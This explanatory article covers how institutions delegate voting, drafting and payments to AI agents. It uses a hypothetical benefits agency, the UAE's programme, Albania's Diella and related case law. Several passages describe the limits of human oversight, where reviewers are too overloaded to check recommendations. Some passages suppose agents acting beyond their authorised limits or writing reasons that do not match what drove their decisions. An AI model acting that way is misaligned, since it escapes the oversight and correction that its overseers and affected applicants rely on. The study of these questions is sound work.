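# Oversight of AI agents that vote, draft and allocate resources in institutions

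## What does it mean for an AI agent to take part in an institution's decisions?

An institution, as the term is used here, is any public body, company, court, association or online organisation whose decisions bind others or commit shared resources, whether or not everyone concerned agrees. For example, a parliament passes a budget, shareholders elect a board, and a benefits office grants or refuses a payment. Software has long stored the files and done the calculations for such decisions. Some institutions have now begun to hand part of the decision-making to AI agents, which are software systems, built on an AI model, that pursue a goal over several steps and act through tools such as databases, payment systems or voting interfaces. Such an agent may vote, draft rules and official letters, or distribute money, benefits and contracts. Albania has given an AI system the title of minister.

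*We need “semantic” alignment on AI government agents* (Parazzoli and Monge, 2026) cites a review of 91 highly cited papers on AI in government. Most of those papers do not specify what kind of system they studied, and many draw conclusions about AI in general that the system they studied cannot support.

### A benefits agency and its agent

In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency pays one-off hardship grants of up to €1,000 to people who suddenly cannot cover rent, heating or food. The law allows a grant when the applicant is "in serious need" and lets the agency set the amount. The agency's AI agent decides 5,000 applications a day. For each, it reads the form and bank statements, looks up the household in the population register and writes to the applicant if a payslip is missing. It then either sets an amount and orders the payment or sends a refusal. If it granted every applicant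 the maximum, it would commit €5 million in a day.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, defines an AI agent in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?* as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, uses tools as needed and adapts to changing inputs. "Agentic AI", the phrase governments prefer in their announcements, generally means several such agents working together over longer periods with little supervision.

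The agency could have bought simpler software. A fixed rule-based program might pay €400 to every applicant with a child and less than €900 of income in the past month. Anyone who reads the rule can predict the result, and the same application always gets the same answer. A scoring tool would only give each file a number, such as an 83% likelihood of eligibility, and leave a caseworker to decide what to do with it. With an agent, nobody has specified in advance which records it will consult or how it will weigh them, and it acts on its own result. William Zhang of the World Bank, quoted by Biometric Update in *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, says agents differ from older automation because they are non-deterministic, so identical cases may get different results, and because they can improvise. Simpler software can still do harm, as benefit scandals in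 the Netherlands and Australia showed.

### Lent authority

An AI agent has only the authority that someone delegates to it. The person or institution it acts for is its principal, in this case the agency. Delegated authority is the defined set of acts that the agent may perform in the principal's name. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci and Lu from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, separates this authority from capability, meaning what a system is technically able to do. The agent's login to the payment system may well allow it to transfer €50,000 to anyone with a bank account, but it is authorized to pay only up to €1,000, and only to applicants in serious need. A human clerk would know the difference, but software needs controls to enforce it, such as a spending cap or a check before each transfer. Without such controls, Bucci and Lu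 warn, systems act to the limits of what they can do. Even good controls capture only part of the original permission, because "serious need" is harder to program than a €1,000 cap.

A proper grant of authority would therefore have to specify the items that Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, lists in Biometric Update's report: the principal, whoever made the grant, the actor, the permitted acts and their limits, whether the actor may act alone, how long the grant is valid, and whether the actor may pass it on. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), uses a broader definition of delegation, in which responsibility and accountability move to the delegate along with authority. That definition is hard to apply to software, which cannot pay damages or resign. In what follows, to delegate means only to pass on permission,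 and the question of who answers for the result remains open.

Discretion is a decision-maker's legal freedom to weigh a case and choose among several lawful outcomes. For example, grants of €300 and €700 may both be lawful for the same family in arrears. The fixed program leaves no such choice at the moment of payment, because whoever set the threshold made the choice for everyone in advance. The agent weighs each family's case individually, which is what the law gave the agency discretion to do.

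Oversight is the power and practical ability to see what an agent does, judge it against the law, stop it and have its acts corrected. An agency may have only part of this. For example, a supervisor who has a perfect record of yesterday's refusals but no way to reopen them can only see and judge what the agent did.

### From advice to execution without review

How much an agent takes part in a decision depends on where in the process a person still has to act. The arrangements form a sequence, and they are easiest to tell apart by what happens to an application when no official acts.

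| Step | What the agent does | If no official acts |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends a grant of €600 | Nothing happens |
| Draft | Writes the decision letter, ready for signature | Nothing happens; the letter stays unsigned |
| Default | Enters a decision that takes effect at 5 p.m. unless a caseworker objects | The decision takes effect |
| Execution | Pays or refuses at once; caseworkers examine the decision afterwards | The decision stands |
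| Execution without review | Pays or refuses at once, and no examination follows | The decision stands unless the applicant complains |

The dividing line falls between draft and default, because from default onward a decision no longer needs an official's approval and takes effect unless an official stops it. Bucci and Lu draw a similar line between systems that analyse or recommend, which exercise no authority, and systems that commit resources or change something, which do. They concede that some arrangements fall in between, where software prepares, filters or routes decisions and so shapes the outcome without formally making the decision.

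The size of this middle ground depends on how much time people have to review the agent's recommendations. Suppose the agency starts cautiously, with the agent only recommending and 20 caseworkers signing the decisions. Each caseworker gets 250 files a day, which leaves about 100 seconds per file in a seven-hour working day. That may be enough time to read the recommendation and click "approve", but not to open the bank statements. Now suppose that disagreeing takes 15 minutes, because the caseworker has to check the documents and write down reasons. A caseworker who disagrees with 28 files has used up the whole day and has not looked at the other 222. A human still formally decides every case, but agreeing is the only answer caseworkers have time for, so the recommendation has in practice become the decision. This can happen even if no caseworker is lazy or gullible. To give every file 15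 minutes, the agency would need 179 caseworkers, and it probably bought the agent to avoid hiring them.

An agent can also make decisions by filtering cases. If it sorts a day's applications into 4,800 clear cases and 200 doubtful ones, and caseworkers carefully examine only the doubtful ones, the agent's sorting has decided the other 4,800.

Tomašev and colleagues treat this as a problem of span of control, or how many subordinates one manager can supervise. They ask how many agents a human expert can reliably oversee without too much fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate, and they expect the answer to vary with the task. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, are more pessimistic and argue that manual checks and periodic reviews cannot keep pace with machine decisions. The arithmetic above supports their view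 for 5,000 grants a day and 20 caseworkers, but not for an agent that prepares three procurement decisions a month.

### What a vote, a draft and a payment change

The risks depend on the kind of act the agent performs. A single vote changes nothing by itself, but once the count closes, the resolution binds every member, including those who voted against it. Until then, a principal may be able to withdraw or correct a vote its agent cast. Afterwards, undoing the result takes a new resolution or a court ruling, and by that time the organisation may have signed the contract that the resolution approved.

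A draft has no legal effect until someone with the authority to adopt it does so, and until then anyone can discard it. Tomašev and colleagues classify drafting an email as reversible and sending it as irreversible, and they want stricter limits on irreversible tasks. Drafting is the least risky of the three roles as long as someone reads the draft. If nobody does, a faulty clause takes effect and binds everyone it covers until the legislature or agency amends it.

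An allocation immediately changes a particular person's legal position by granting or denying them a right to the money. The agency can formally reverse either decision, by reclaiming a grant or paying late after a refusal. But a wrong payment costs the agency at most €1,000, plus the unpleasant work of recovering it from a poor household, while an applicant who is wrongly refused may lose a flat that a late payment won't bring back. The agency could therefore let the agent make payments on its own but only draft refusals. The harm also grows with the volume of decisions. If the agent gets one decision in a hundred wrong, that affects 50 people a day, and a fault that takes 20 working days to surface will have affected 1,000.

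The cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States also advise organisations to put reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency gains, according to ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*. They tell organisations to expect agents to behave unexpectedly.

### The United Arab Emirates' programme

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the most ambitious public plan of this kind. In April 2026 its Cabinet announced that AI agents would deliver half of government services within two years. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, wrote that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time", as The National reported in *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI in two years* (2026). Taken literally, this means AI would carry out decisions itself, perhaps without review.

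The first agents the government launched had a more modest role, giving advice and doing some drafting. They were introduced in May for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. According to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026), they mostly support staff: the procurement agents help purchasing teams, the tax agent improves data checks, and the customer service agent finds information for the human who is talking to the customer.

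On 25 November 2026 the Cabinet approved a strategy for agentic AI and a common platform, FedAI, on which federal bodies are to develop and run their agents. The state news agency WAM (2026) lists the targets:

- a move to "models supported by Agentic AI" across 50% of government operations, services and procedures
- training for 80,000 federal employees
- at least 90% of agentic AI models and systems inside secure government infrastructure
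- at least 50% less time for carrying out operations and developing strategies
- a 90% improvement in the quality and accuracy of government outputs

Two days later the government named 17 partners for FedAI. The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) describes FedAI as a way to manage government processes with little human intervention. Mira, an agent meant to let people use government services in their own words, should follow in March 2027.

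"Supported by" can describe very different roles for an agent. A ministry could meet the target with agents that only advise, or with agents that refuse applications without human review. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at the finance company Reem Finance, says that 50% is achievable if it means AI-assisted or AI-enabled services, but that full autonomy in complex areas remains constrained. WAM's account of the Cabinet meeting includes no list of tasks that an agent may decide and no method for measuring a 90% gain in accuracy.

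The closest thing to a public rule comes from a panel discussion in October, where Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, said that officials had mapped all government services. He said about 70% of them could tolerate some use of AI, while in the remaining 30% the risk of a mistake was too high. Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* reports that he also announced a system that logs every action of every federal AI agent, and said that the institution that deploys an agent is responsible for any harm to a citizen. He drew "a red line" at agents making decisions that would affect a person's livelihood. Press accounts differ on higher-risk services that fall short of that line. Gulf News writes that they require stricter oversight, whereas Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026) reports that services in need of closer scrutiny are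 excluded for now.

Under this rule the hardship-grant agent would be illegitimate in the UAE. Elsewhere it would be a model case, because the World Economic Forum (2026) ranks eligibility assessment first among the government processes that suit agentic AI. The line is also hard to draw. Al Olama gave passport renewal as a suitable low-risk task, but it is low-risk only if the renewal is approved. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, who called the plan reckless when it came out in April, imagine in *Beware of Government by AI* a migrant worker whose residency renewal fails because the system cannot parse his employer's filings. He could lose his livelihood over what the department considers routine paperwork. A rule that classifies services by name will miss such cases. It would also have to distinguish between outcomes, based on how a refusal affects the person who receives it.

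AI agents already handle some smaller government services. According to Biometric Update, Abu Dhabi's TAMM AutoGov renews disability cards and trade licences before they expire, without waiting for a request, and Ukraine's Diia.AI issues income certificates through a chat window. Both mostly give people things they are already entitled to, which may be why these services came first.

In *Governing with agentic AI*, the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026) writes that agents could bring real value to public services, but that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep such systems safe, secure and trustworthy. Its members come from governments with different legal traditions and write in their own name, without committing the OECD. They give this shared problem, more than any formal mandate, as their reason for working together. Eichholtzer's assessment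 for the World Bank makes the concern more specific. She rates governments' ability to identify the person who approves an agent's action as strong, and their ability to establish on whose behalf the agent acts as partial. She lists the ability to confirm that a given action falls within the agent's authority as "to be built".

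## May an institution lawfully hand a decision to a machine?

A company or an association may give an AI agent any task that its own rules, its contracts and the general law leave open, whereas a public body may do only what the law empowers it to do. Before the benefits agency lets its agent pay or refuse grants, it has to show that some law lets it decide by machine, that it still exercises whatever discretion it has, that it can give reasons, and that the applicant gets a hearing. Germany, France, Australia and the United Kingdom all permit some automated decisions, in which no human weighs the individual case, but they differ on which ones.

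### The power must come from law

To lawfully hand a decision to a machine, an agency must be able to name a provision that allows a machine to make that particular decision. Statutes usually give a power to a named office, such as a minister or the head of a department, and courts have long let officials act in that person's name. In the leading English case, *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal reasoned that ministers cannot take thousands of decisions personally and that they answer to Parliament for the officials they choose. This reasoning applies poorly to software, because software holds no post and no superior can discipline it.

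Some legislatures have closed the gap. Under section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998, a computer may take benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 treats the output of an approved computer program as the decision of the department's head. Both provisions were written when such programs applied fixed rules, but their wording also covers AI agents. They settle who has the power to decide, but not whether a machine may exercise judgment in a case. The EU's AI Act regulates risky systems but does not give any authority the power to decide by machine.

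### Albania's virtual minister

The most prominent dispute about legal basis concerns Diella, an AI system that received the title of minister in Albania. Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's online services platform. AP (2025) reported that Prime Minister Edi Rama picked it for his new cabinet on 12 September to tackle corruption. According to Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister*, its task was to oversee public procurement.

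The president's decrees did not go as far as the announcement. They made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister" named Diella, but gave it no seat in the Council of Ministers. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* describes how Rama relied on this wording when he gave the avatar the floor in parliament. The avatar's speech included a complaint that being called unconstitutional had hurt.

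Most of what Diella is known to do has little to do with procurement. Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* reprints the description on the Council of Ministers' website, which counts 972,000 interactions with citizens up to September 2025 and 36,000 documents carrying Diella's digital seal. The description lists better access to services and the digitisation of state documents among Diella's aims, but not tenders. In November 2026 the government released a video message in Diella's voice, which the news site 24-ore transcribed in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. The message gives totals of over 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents. In the current version, people type or say what they need, and the system opens the right service and helps them until the document is ready. The message presents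 procurement as a new assignment.

Rama has said that, under that assignment, a central purchasing body will buy for state institutions, and AI will analyse risks and prepare documents. *Rama on the new procurement model* adds that Diella will manage a virtual file on each business, so that bidders no longer have to collect their own paperwork. Kokonozi (2026), in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, reported for the public broadcaster RTSH that a second assistant, Gjoni, will soon join. These are advisory and drafting roles, and none of the accounts describes a tender that Diella has awarded. A bidder could still lose a contract because of this work, for example if its virtual file lacks a valid tax certificate or a high risk score puts officials off.

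The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which built Diella and is to run it, is at the centre of a criminal investigation. The Albanian news site 24-ore summarises a report on the investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists. Prosecutors suspect AKSHI's leaders of rigging tenders for a criminal group, and the authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. No court has convicted anyone, and the suspect tenders do not include Diella's development. Prosecutors also suspect the group of arranging the abduction of an IT entrepreneur in August 2025. He says his captors threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his company's complaints about more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

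Even if Diella has no faults, a system that screens bids depends on the people who supply its data and maintain it. Erjon Curraj, a digital transformation expert whom OCCRP interviewed, asks who checks that data and who guarantees its integrity. Software cannot do this on its own, and if the allegations are true, some of the people in charge of the system had reasons to want the data to be wrong.

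#### What the Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike the Diella passages from both decrees. According to NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025), they argued that the president had exceeded his powers because only parliament can create a body of ministerial rank. On 8 October 2026 the Court rejected their request by a majority, without deciding whether an AI system may be a minister.

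The Court rejected the request because it found that it lacked jurisdiction under Article 131 of the constitution, according to its announcement, reprinted in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026). The Court may review normative acts, meaning general rules, but the contested passages address one person, the prime minister. It may settle disputes over powers between state bodies, but the 39 members were not party to such a dispute and had lost no powers. It may also check whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, but Diella does not hold one.

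The full reasoning followed on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the Court's description of the virtual minister as a program without legal capacity, which has no rights of its own and lacks the organisation, assets and separate responsibility of a ministry. The Court also found that the decree alone is not a sufficient legal basis for new powers, duties or structures. This finding helped to place the decree outside what the Court could review, but it also means the government cannot rely on the decree alone to let Diella award a contract. *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) quotes the finding under a headline that attributes to the Court the view that creating the platform is within the prime minister's powers, but the reasoning it reproduces does not go that far.

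The Court's remarks about AI in general are a separate matter, because the rejection did not depend on them. It called the issue new and stated that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) sets out the conditions that the Court attached to official use of AI:

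- a clear and predictable legal framework, above all where the results can affect people's rights
- human and institutional oversight, with protection against discrimination and cyber attacks
- the ability to suspend the system if someone may have manipulated its data
- responsibility that stays with the body or official to whom the law gave the power

Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They wanted the Court to examine the merits, arguing that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and they did not accept that calling Diella a minister was only a matter of image. Another judge agreed with the result but thought the majority should have stopped after finding that the decrees contained no general rule. The opposition had not asked about the Court's other powers, and ruling on them could bar later applicants from raising these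 points. The merits remain undecided, and the decrees stand for now.

### Whoever has discretion must exercise it

Even an institution with a valid power must exercise judgement where the law requires it. Someone given discretion by law may not pass it to somebody else without permission, and may not bind it in advance with a rule that allows no exceptions. The second prohibition comes from cases such as *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), which also concerned grants. The ministry refused to subsidise any item costing less than £25, and British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords let the refusal stand, holding that a ministry that handles many applications may have such a policy as long as it stays willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

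The test is whether an applicant's particular circumstances could have changed the outcome. A fixed program fails this test whenever the law calls for judgement, because it cannot consider facts its designers did not foresee. An AI agent can read a letter about such a fact and raise the grant from €300 to €700, but it is then making a judgement that the law assigned to the agency's officials.

In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion here means choosing what to do once the legal conditions are met, such as how much to pay. An authority has a margin of assessment in the rarer cases where courts let it judge for itself whether a condition is met, as with examination grades. Because the grant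 agent sets amounts, section 35a would rule it out. Social benefits, however, come under a separate code. Section 31a of its tenth book does not expressly ban automating discretionary decisions, but it allows automation only if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. An agency could probably automate routine payments on that basis, but an official would have to handle an application with many unusual facts.

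Australia's Federal Court has considered the more basic question of whether there can be a decision if nobody has made up their mind. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax official had entered data into a template, and the system produced a letter offering to settle a debt for a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. Mr Pintarich paid. The tax office then demanded further interest and argued that it had never decided to waive it. Two of the three judges agreed. They held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that the mental process was missing here. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep pace with automation, and he worried that the state could otherwise disown letters on which citizens had reasonably relied.

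The majority's test in *Pintarich* protects officials from being bound by letters their own software produces, which is hard to defend when the citizen has read the letter more carefully than the official has. Under that test, if the grant agent promised an applicant €700, the agency could later say the promise was not a decision. A statute can prevent this by treating the program's output as an official's decision, as Australia's social security law does. The problem therefore arises where no such clause exists.

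### Reasons and a hearing

An applicant who is refused needs to know why so that she can judge whether to appeal. The agency meets this requirement if it can state which facts and rules led to the refusal, in terms she can understand and a court can check. A language model can write fluent reasons for almost any outcome, but those reasons may not match what actually led to the decision, and it is hard to know whether they do.

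In decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that extended automated decisions in public administration. It did so because of the law's safeguards. The authority must tell people that an algorithm made the decision and, on request, explain its main features. An official handling an internal appeal may not rely on the algorithm alone. If the authority cannot explain how the algorithm works without revealing protected secrets, it may not base a decision solely on that algorithm.

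The Council added that the authority must control the system well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it processed the case. A public body therefore may not base a decision solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without the body's control and validation. This is narrower than a ban on machine learning, because a model that learned from old cases and whose settings then stay fixed does not revise its rules while it runs. An agent that saves notes on past applications and uses them for later ones comes much closer to what is banned. Even a fixed model is hard to reconcile with the rest of the decision, which approved algorithms that apply rules and criteria the authority has defined in advance. Officials can list those criteria for a conventional program, but an instruction to a model such as "decide whether the household is in serious need"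 is hardly a criterion in that sense.

The EU's Court of Justice has since specified what counts as a useful explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract for about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every computing step is sufficient, but it may be enough to show how far different data would have changed the result. The benefits agency could do this by running the file again with €100 less income. If its agent can treat identical files differently, the agency would have to run each version many times before it could truthfully tell the applicant that her income made the difference. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the supervisory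 authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

An applicant's right to a hearing means that, before a decision against her takes effect, she can present facts the agency did not ask for and those facts can affect the result. For automated acts, section 28 of the German Administrative Procedure Act lets authorities skip the prior hearing, but section 24 requires them to consider relevant facts from the person concerned that the automatic procedure would not pick up. An agent that chats with applicants may collect more of these facts than a form does, but this amounts to a hearing only if the facts can affect the decision. An applicant has not been heard if she explains that her payslip is missing because her employer went bankrupt and the agent just repeats its request for the payslip.

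### When a human signature counts

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies and public bodies to make decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions if the person has explicitly consented, if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. A public agency will normally need the last exception, so it again needs a legal basis for automating the decision.

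The word "solely" matters because an institution could try to avoid the rule by having a machine produce a recommendation and someone else formally decide. The Court of Justice partly prevented this in *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated how likely a woman was to repay her debts, and a lender turned her down. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a figure. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the person would have had no useful protection, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would not count as having decided.

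The same reasoning could also apply to the caseworkers who have 100 seconds for each recommendation, although *SCHUFA* concerned two separate companies and the caseworkers work for the agency that runs the agent. European data protection authorities had already written in their 2018 guidelines that token human involvement does not take a decision outside Article 22, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. If caseworkers approve 249 of 250 files a day without opening a bank statement, the agency would struggle to show that their review is more than token.

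### Reform in the United Kingdom and Australia

The UK inherited Article 22 and has loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the general prohibition with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which have applied since February 2026. Organisations may now take significant decisions without meaningful human involvement on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. They must inform the person, let her comment on the decision and contest it, and have a human intervene if she asks. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data such as health records, so they would cover a hardship application with a hospital letter attached but might not cover one about a broken boiler.

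The reform changes data protection law but gives public bodies no new power to decide by machine, so the limits on delegation and discretion remain. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, added automated decisions in the public sector to its work programme in September 2025 to address those limits. The project is at an early stage, well before a bill.

Australia's reforms followed the Robodebt scandal, in which the government unlawfully used an automated system to recover supposed benefit debts. In July 2023 the royal commission on Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, with clear routes to review and explanations in plain language. The Attorney-General's Department opened a consultation on such a framework in November 2024. Amendments to the Privacy Act impose a narrower duty from 10 December 2026. Organisations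 will have to disclose in their privacy policies what personal information they use in computer programs that make, or substantially help to make, decisions with significant effects. Applicants will be able to learn that an agency uses such a program, but the amendments give them no right to have a person look at their case.

### A grant for "exceptional circumstances"

Many lawyers would say that machines may apply rules but people should exercise discretion. Australia's Administrative Review Council, which advised the federal government, likewise said in *Automated Assistance in Administrative Decision Making* (2004) that expert systems should not automate the exercise of discretion. To test this view, suppose the hardship law bars a second grant within twelve months unless there are "exceptional circumstances". A woman who received €600 in January for rent arrears applies again in March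 because her former partner has emptied their joint account.

Any program can easily check the twelve months. The emptied account is harder to assess, and in 2004 no software could have made much of her letter. A current AI agent can read the letter, find the transfer in the bank statement and compare her situation with earlier cases. The claim that machines cannot recognise unusual facts is therefore now a weak basis for the rule. The argument from authority remains, which is that the legislature gave this judgement to officials who are accountable for it.

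That argument depends on knowing which judgements are discretionary, and this can depend somewhat arbitrarily on how the law is worded. If the German legislature wrote that the agency "may" pay in exceptional circumstances, the ban on automating discretion would apply. If it wrote "must", German courts would normally treat "exceptional circumstances" as a legal condition that they can review in full, and the ban would not apply, even though the question about the woman's bank account and what she stands to lose would be the same.

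A common compromise is to let the machine handle ordinary cases and pass exceptional ones to an official. But sorting the cases decides some of them, and here the agent would have to judge whether a case is exceptional, which is the question the law left to officials.

Defenders of automation reply, with good evidence, that human decisions are worse than they look. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) found in *Refugee Roulette* that Colombian asylum applicants in the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Differences in the cases are unlikely to explain a gap of that size. If two caseworkers differ half as much over what counts as exceptional, the woman's grant depends heavily on which of them reads her letter. An agency can at least test an agent by giving it the same file a hundred times and counting the refusals, which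 would be impractical with a caseworker.

This is a strong argument for testing and for clearer guidance to officials, but a weaker one for handing over the decision. An agent can also be inconsistent, or it can repeat the same mistake in every similar case. If it treats an emptied joint account as an ordinary family dispute, every applicant in that position loses, whereas some of twenty caseworkers would probably have paid. A later correction reaches only those who complain. Even a perfectly even-handed agent would need a law that lets it decide, because inconsistency among officials does not transfer their powers to anyone else.

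If the legislature permits it, the agency could also let the agent pay second grants on its own and only draft refusals for caseworkers to check. Even if 400 of the day's 5,000 applications were second requests and the agent proposed to refuse them all, checking them at 15 minutes each would take 100 hours, about a day's work for 15 of the agency's 20 caseworkers.

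## What happens when AI agents vote?

A public body needs a law that allows it to let a machine decide, but most private voters do not. A shareholder or a member of an online organisation may vote for any reason or none, and may usually let someone else vote for them. People who vote on behalf of others, such as fund managers, have stricter duties.

No known legislature or public election lets an AI system cast a vote. Diella has addressed Albania's parliament but has no vote there. A human legislator could still promise to follow a machine's advice. Steve Endacott, a businessman who stood for the UK Parliament in 2024, campaigned through a chatbot called AI Steve and promised to take his voting instructions from the people who used it. He won 179 votes. If he had been elected, he would have voted in Parliament in person, and his votes there would legally have been his own.

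### Shares held for other people

Shareholders can authorise someone else to cast their votes, which is called proxy voting. A pension fund that hires an asset manager often gives it this authority along with the power to buy and sell shares. Large managers have to vote at thousands of meetings a year, so most have relied on proxy advisers, firms that research each resolution and recommend a vote. Two of these firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, dominate the market.

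In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm stopped using proxy advisers for its votes at US companies. It replaced them with Proxy IQ, an in-house AI platform that manages votes and analyses data on more than 3,000 annual meetings, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares*. Fortune (2026) reported that the firm would rely solely on this platform, which sounds as if software casts the votes. Private Banker International, citing an internal memo seen by The Wall Street Journal, describes a more limited role in which Proxy IQ produces recommendations for portfolio managers.

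That fits J.P. Morgan Asset Management's own rules. Under its *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026), named staff run the process with portfolio managers. A written guideline settles many routine items in advance, and staff must record any override. Staff decide mergers, executive pay and other contested matters case by case. For some holdings, such as those where JPMorgan has a conflict of interest, an outside voting service may decide instead.

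How much the staff really decide depends on their workload. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) lists a specialist team of 31 people worldwide for $4.3 trillion in assets. If they alone handled the US meetings, each would have almost 100, most within a few weeks in spring. Portfolio managers share the work, but the best evidence of independent judgement would be how often recommendations are rejected.

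US law regulates an investment adviser's conduct but leaves its choice of tools open. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, as summarised in PolicyRisk's *SEC Extends Proxy Voting Rule Comment Period* (2026), an adviser who votes clients' shares must adopt written policies designed to serve the clients' best interest, supply those policies on request, and tell clients how to find out how it voted. It must also keep voting records, as Seward & Kissel's *Revisiting RIA Proxy Voting Responsibilities* notes. None of these duties specifically requires notice that AI took part. In its guidelines, JPMorgan promises to keep documents "created by JPMAM personnel" that were material to a decision. An analysis written by Proxy IQ fits that wording poorly, although it may be the most useful document for reconstructing the vote.

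In a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, Brian Daly, who directs the SEC's investment management division, encouraged advisers to consider AI agents. Speaking only for himself, he added that people need to review the output and that AI should enhance human judgement without replacing it. He complained that many advisers had let proxy advisers' recommendations become their default vote, which takes effort to override. An in-house recommendation can become a default in the same way. SEC staff were still working on policy in this area in July, according to Dechert's *SEC’s Daly Renews Call for Engagement on Advisers Voting Proxies*.

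A client can withdraw the mandate by changing its agreement with the manager, since the two may agree that the manager votes only in limited circumstances or not at all. An investor in a fund has less control and can usually only sell her units, unless the fund lets investors direct their share of the votes.

### Token votes

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is an online body whose rules and treasury run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Members typically get votes in proportion to the number of tokens they own. A program counts the votes and can pay out money according to the result. It accepts votes from whoever controls the wallet, the cryptographic account that holds the tokens. The legal position is less clear, since some DAOs have registered as companies while others have no legal form.

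Realms, a platform for DAOs on the Solana blockchain, publishes instructions for handing votes to an AI agent. The owner signs a transaction that names the agent's wallet as delegate. The agent watches for new proposals, passes their text and attached transactions to a language model, and casts a vote signed with its own key. Unlike Proxy IQ, which gives advice, the agent casts votes that nobody has to approve individually.

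The owner keeps the tokens, so the agent cannot sell them. The owner can also revoke the delegation at any time, but this only prevents later votes. Once a proposal has passed and a waiting period has ended, anyone, including another bot, can trigger the payment it authorises.

This technical possibility has seen little use so far. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey since updated to 1 September 2026, classified 855 blockchain projects involving AI agents and found only 10 that described agents as taking part in governance. Excluding Internet Computer, a general-purpose blockchain whose description only touches on the idea, those projects had a combined market value of $50 million, out of $15.46 billion for all 855. Many other projects mention agents and governance together, but often they mean only that people who buy the token can vote. The survey relies on how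 projects describe themselves, so it would miss someone quietly running a voting bot in an ordinary DAO.

Shen and colleagues also found no project that reported using agents in production to check whether a DAO carries out what its members approved. Suppose members vote to pay an auditor $50,000, but the attached transaction sends the money to the proposer's wallet. A checking agent would compare the payment with the resolution and raise an alarm or, if authorized, block the transfer. Without such a check, faster voting may mean that nobody looks at the transaction.

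### Representatives in a deliberation

Personal AI representatives are meant for a different problem: most people affected by a decision never take part in discussing it. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys describe Habermolt, a public platform they built during the 2026 Cooperative AI Research Fellowship. Its participants have no legal vote, and the result isn't binding unless an institution adopts it.

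Each participant's agent first interviews her and saves what it learns in its memory. It looks through the open deliberations at intervals she has chosen and joins those where it is confident that it can represent her. Some agents propose statements that the group might accept, every agent ranks them, and the highest-ranked statement wins. The participant can later edit the opinions and statements her agent produced, and the platform immediately recalculates the result.

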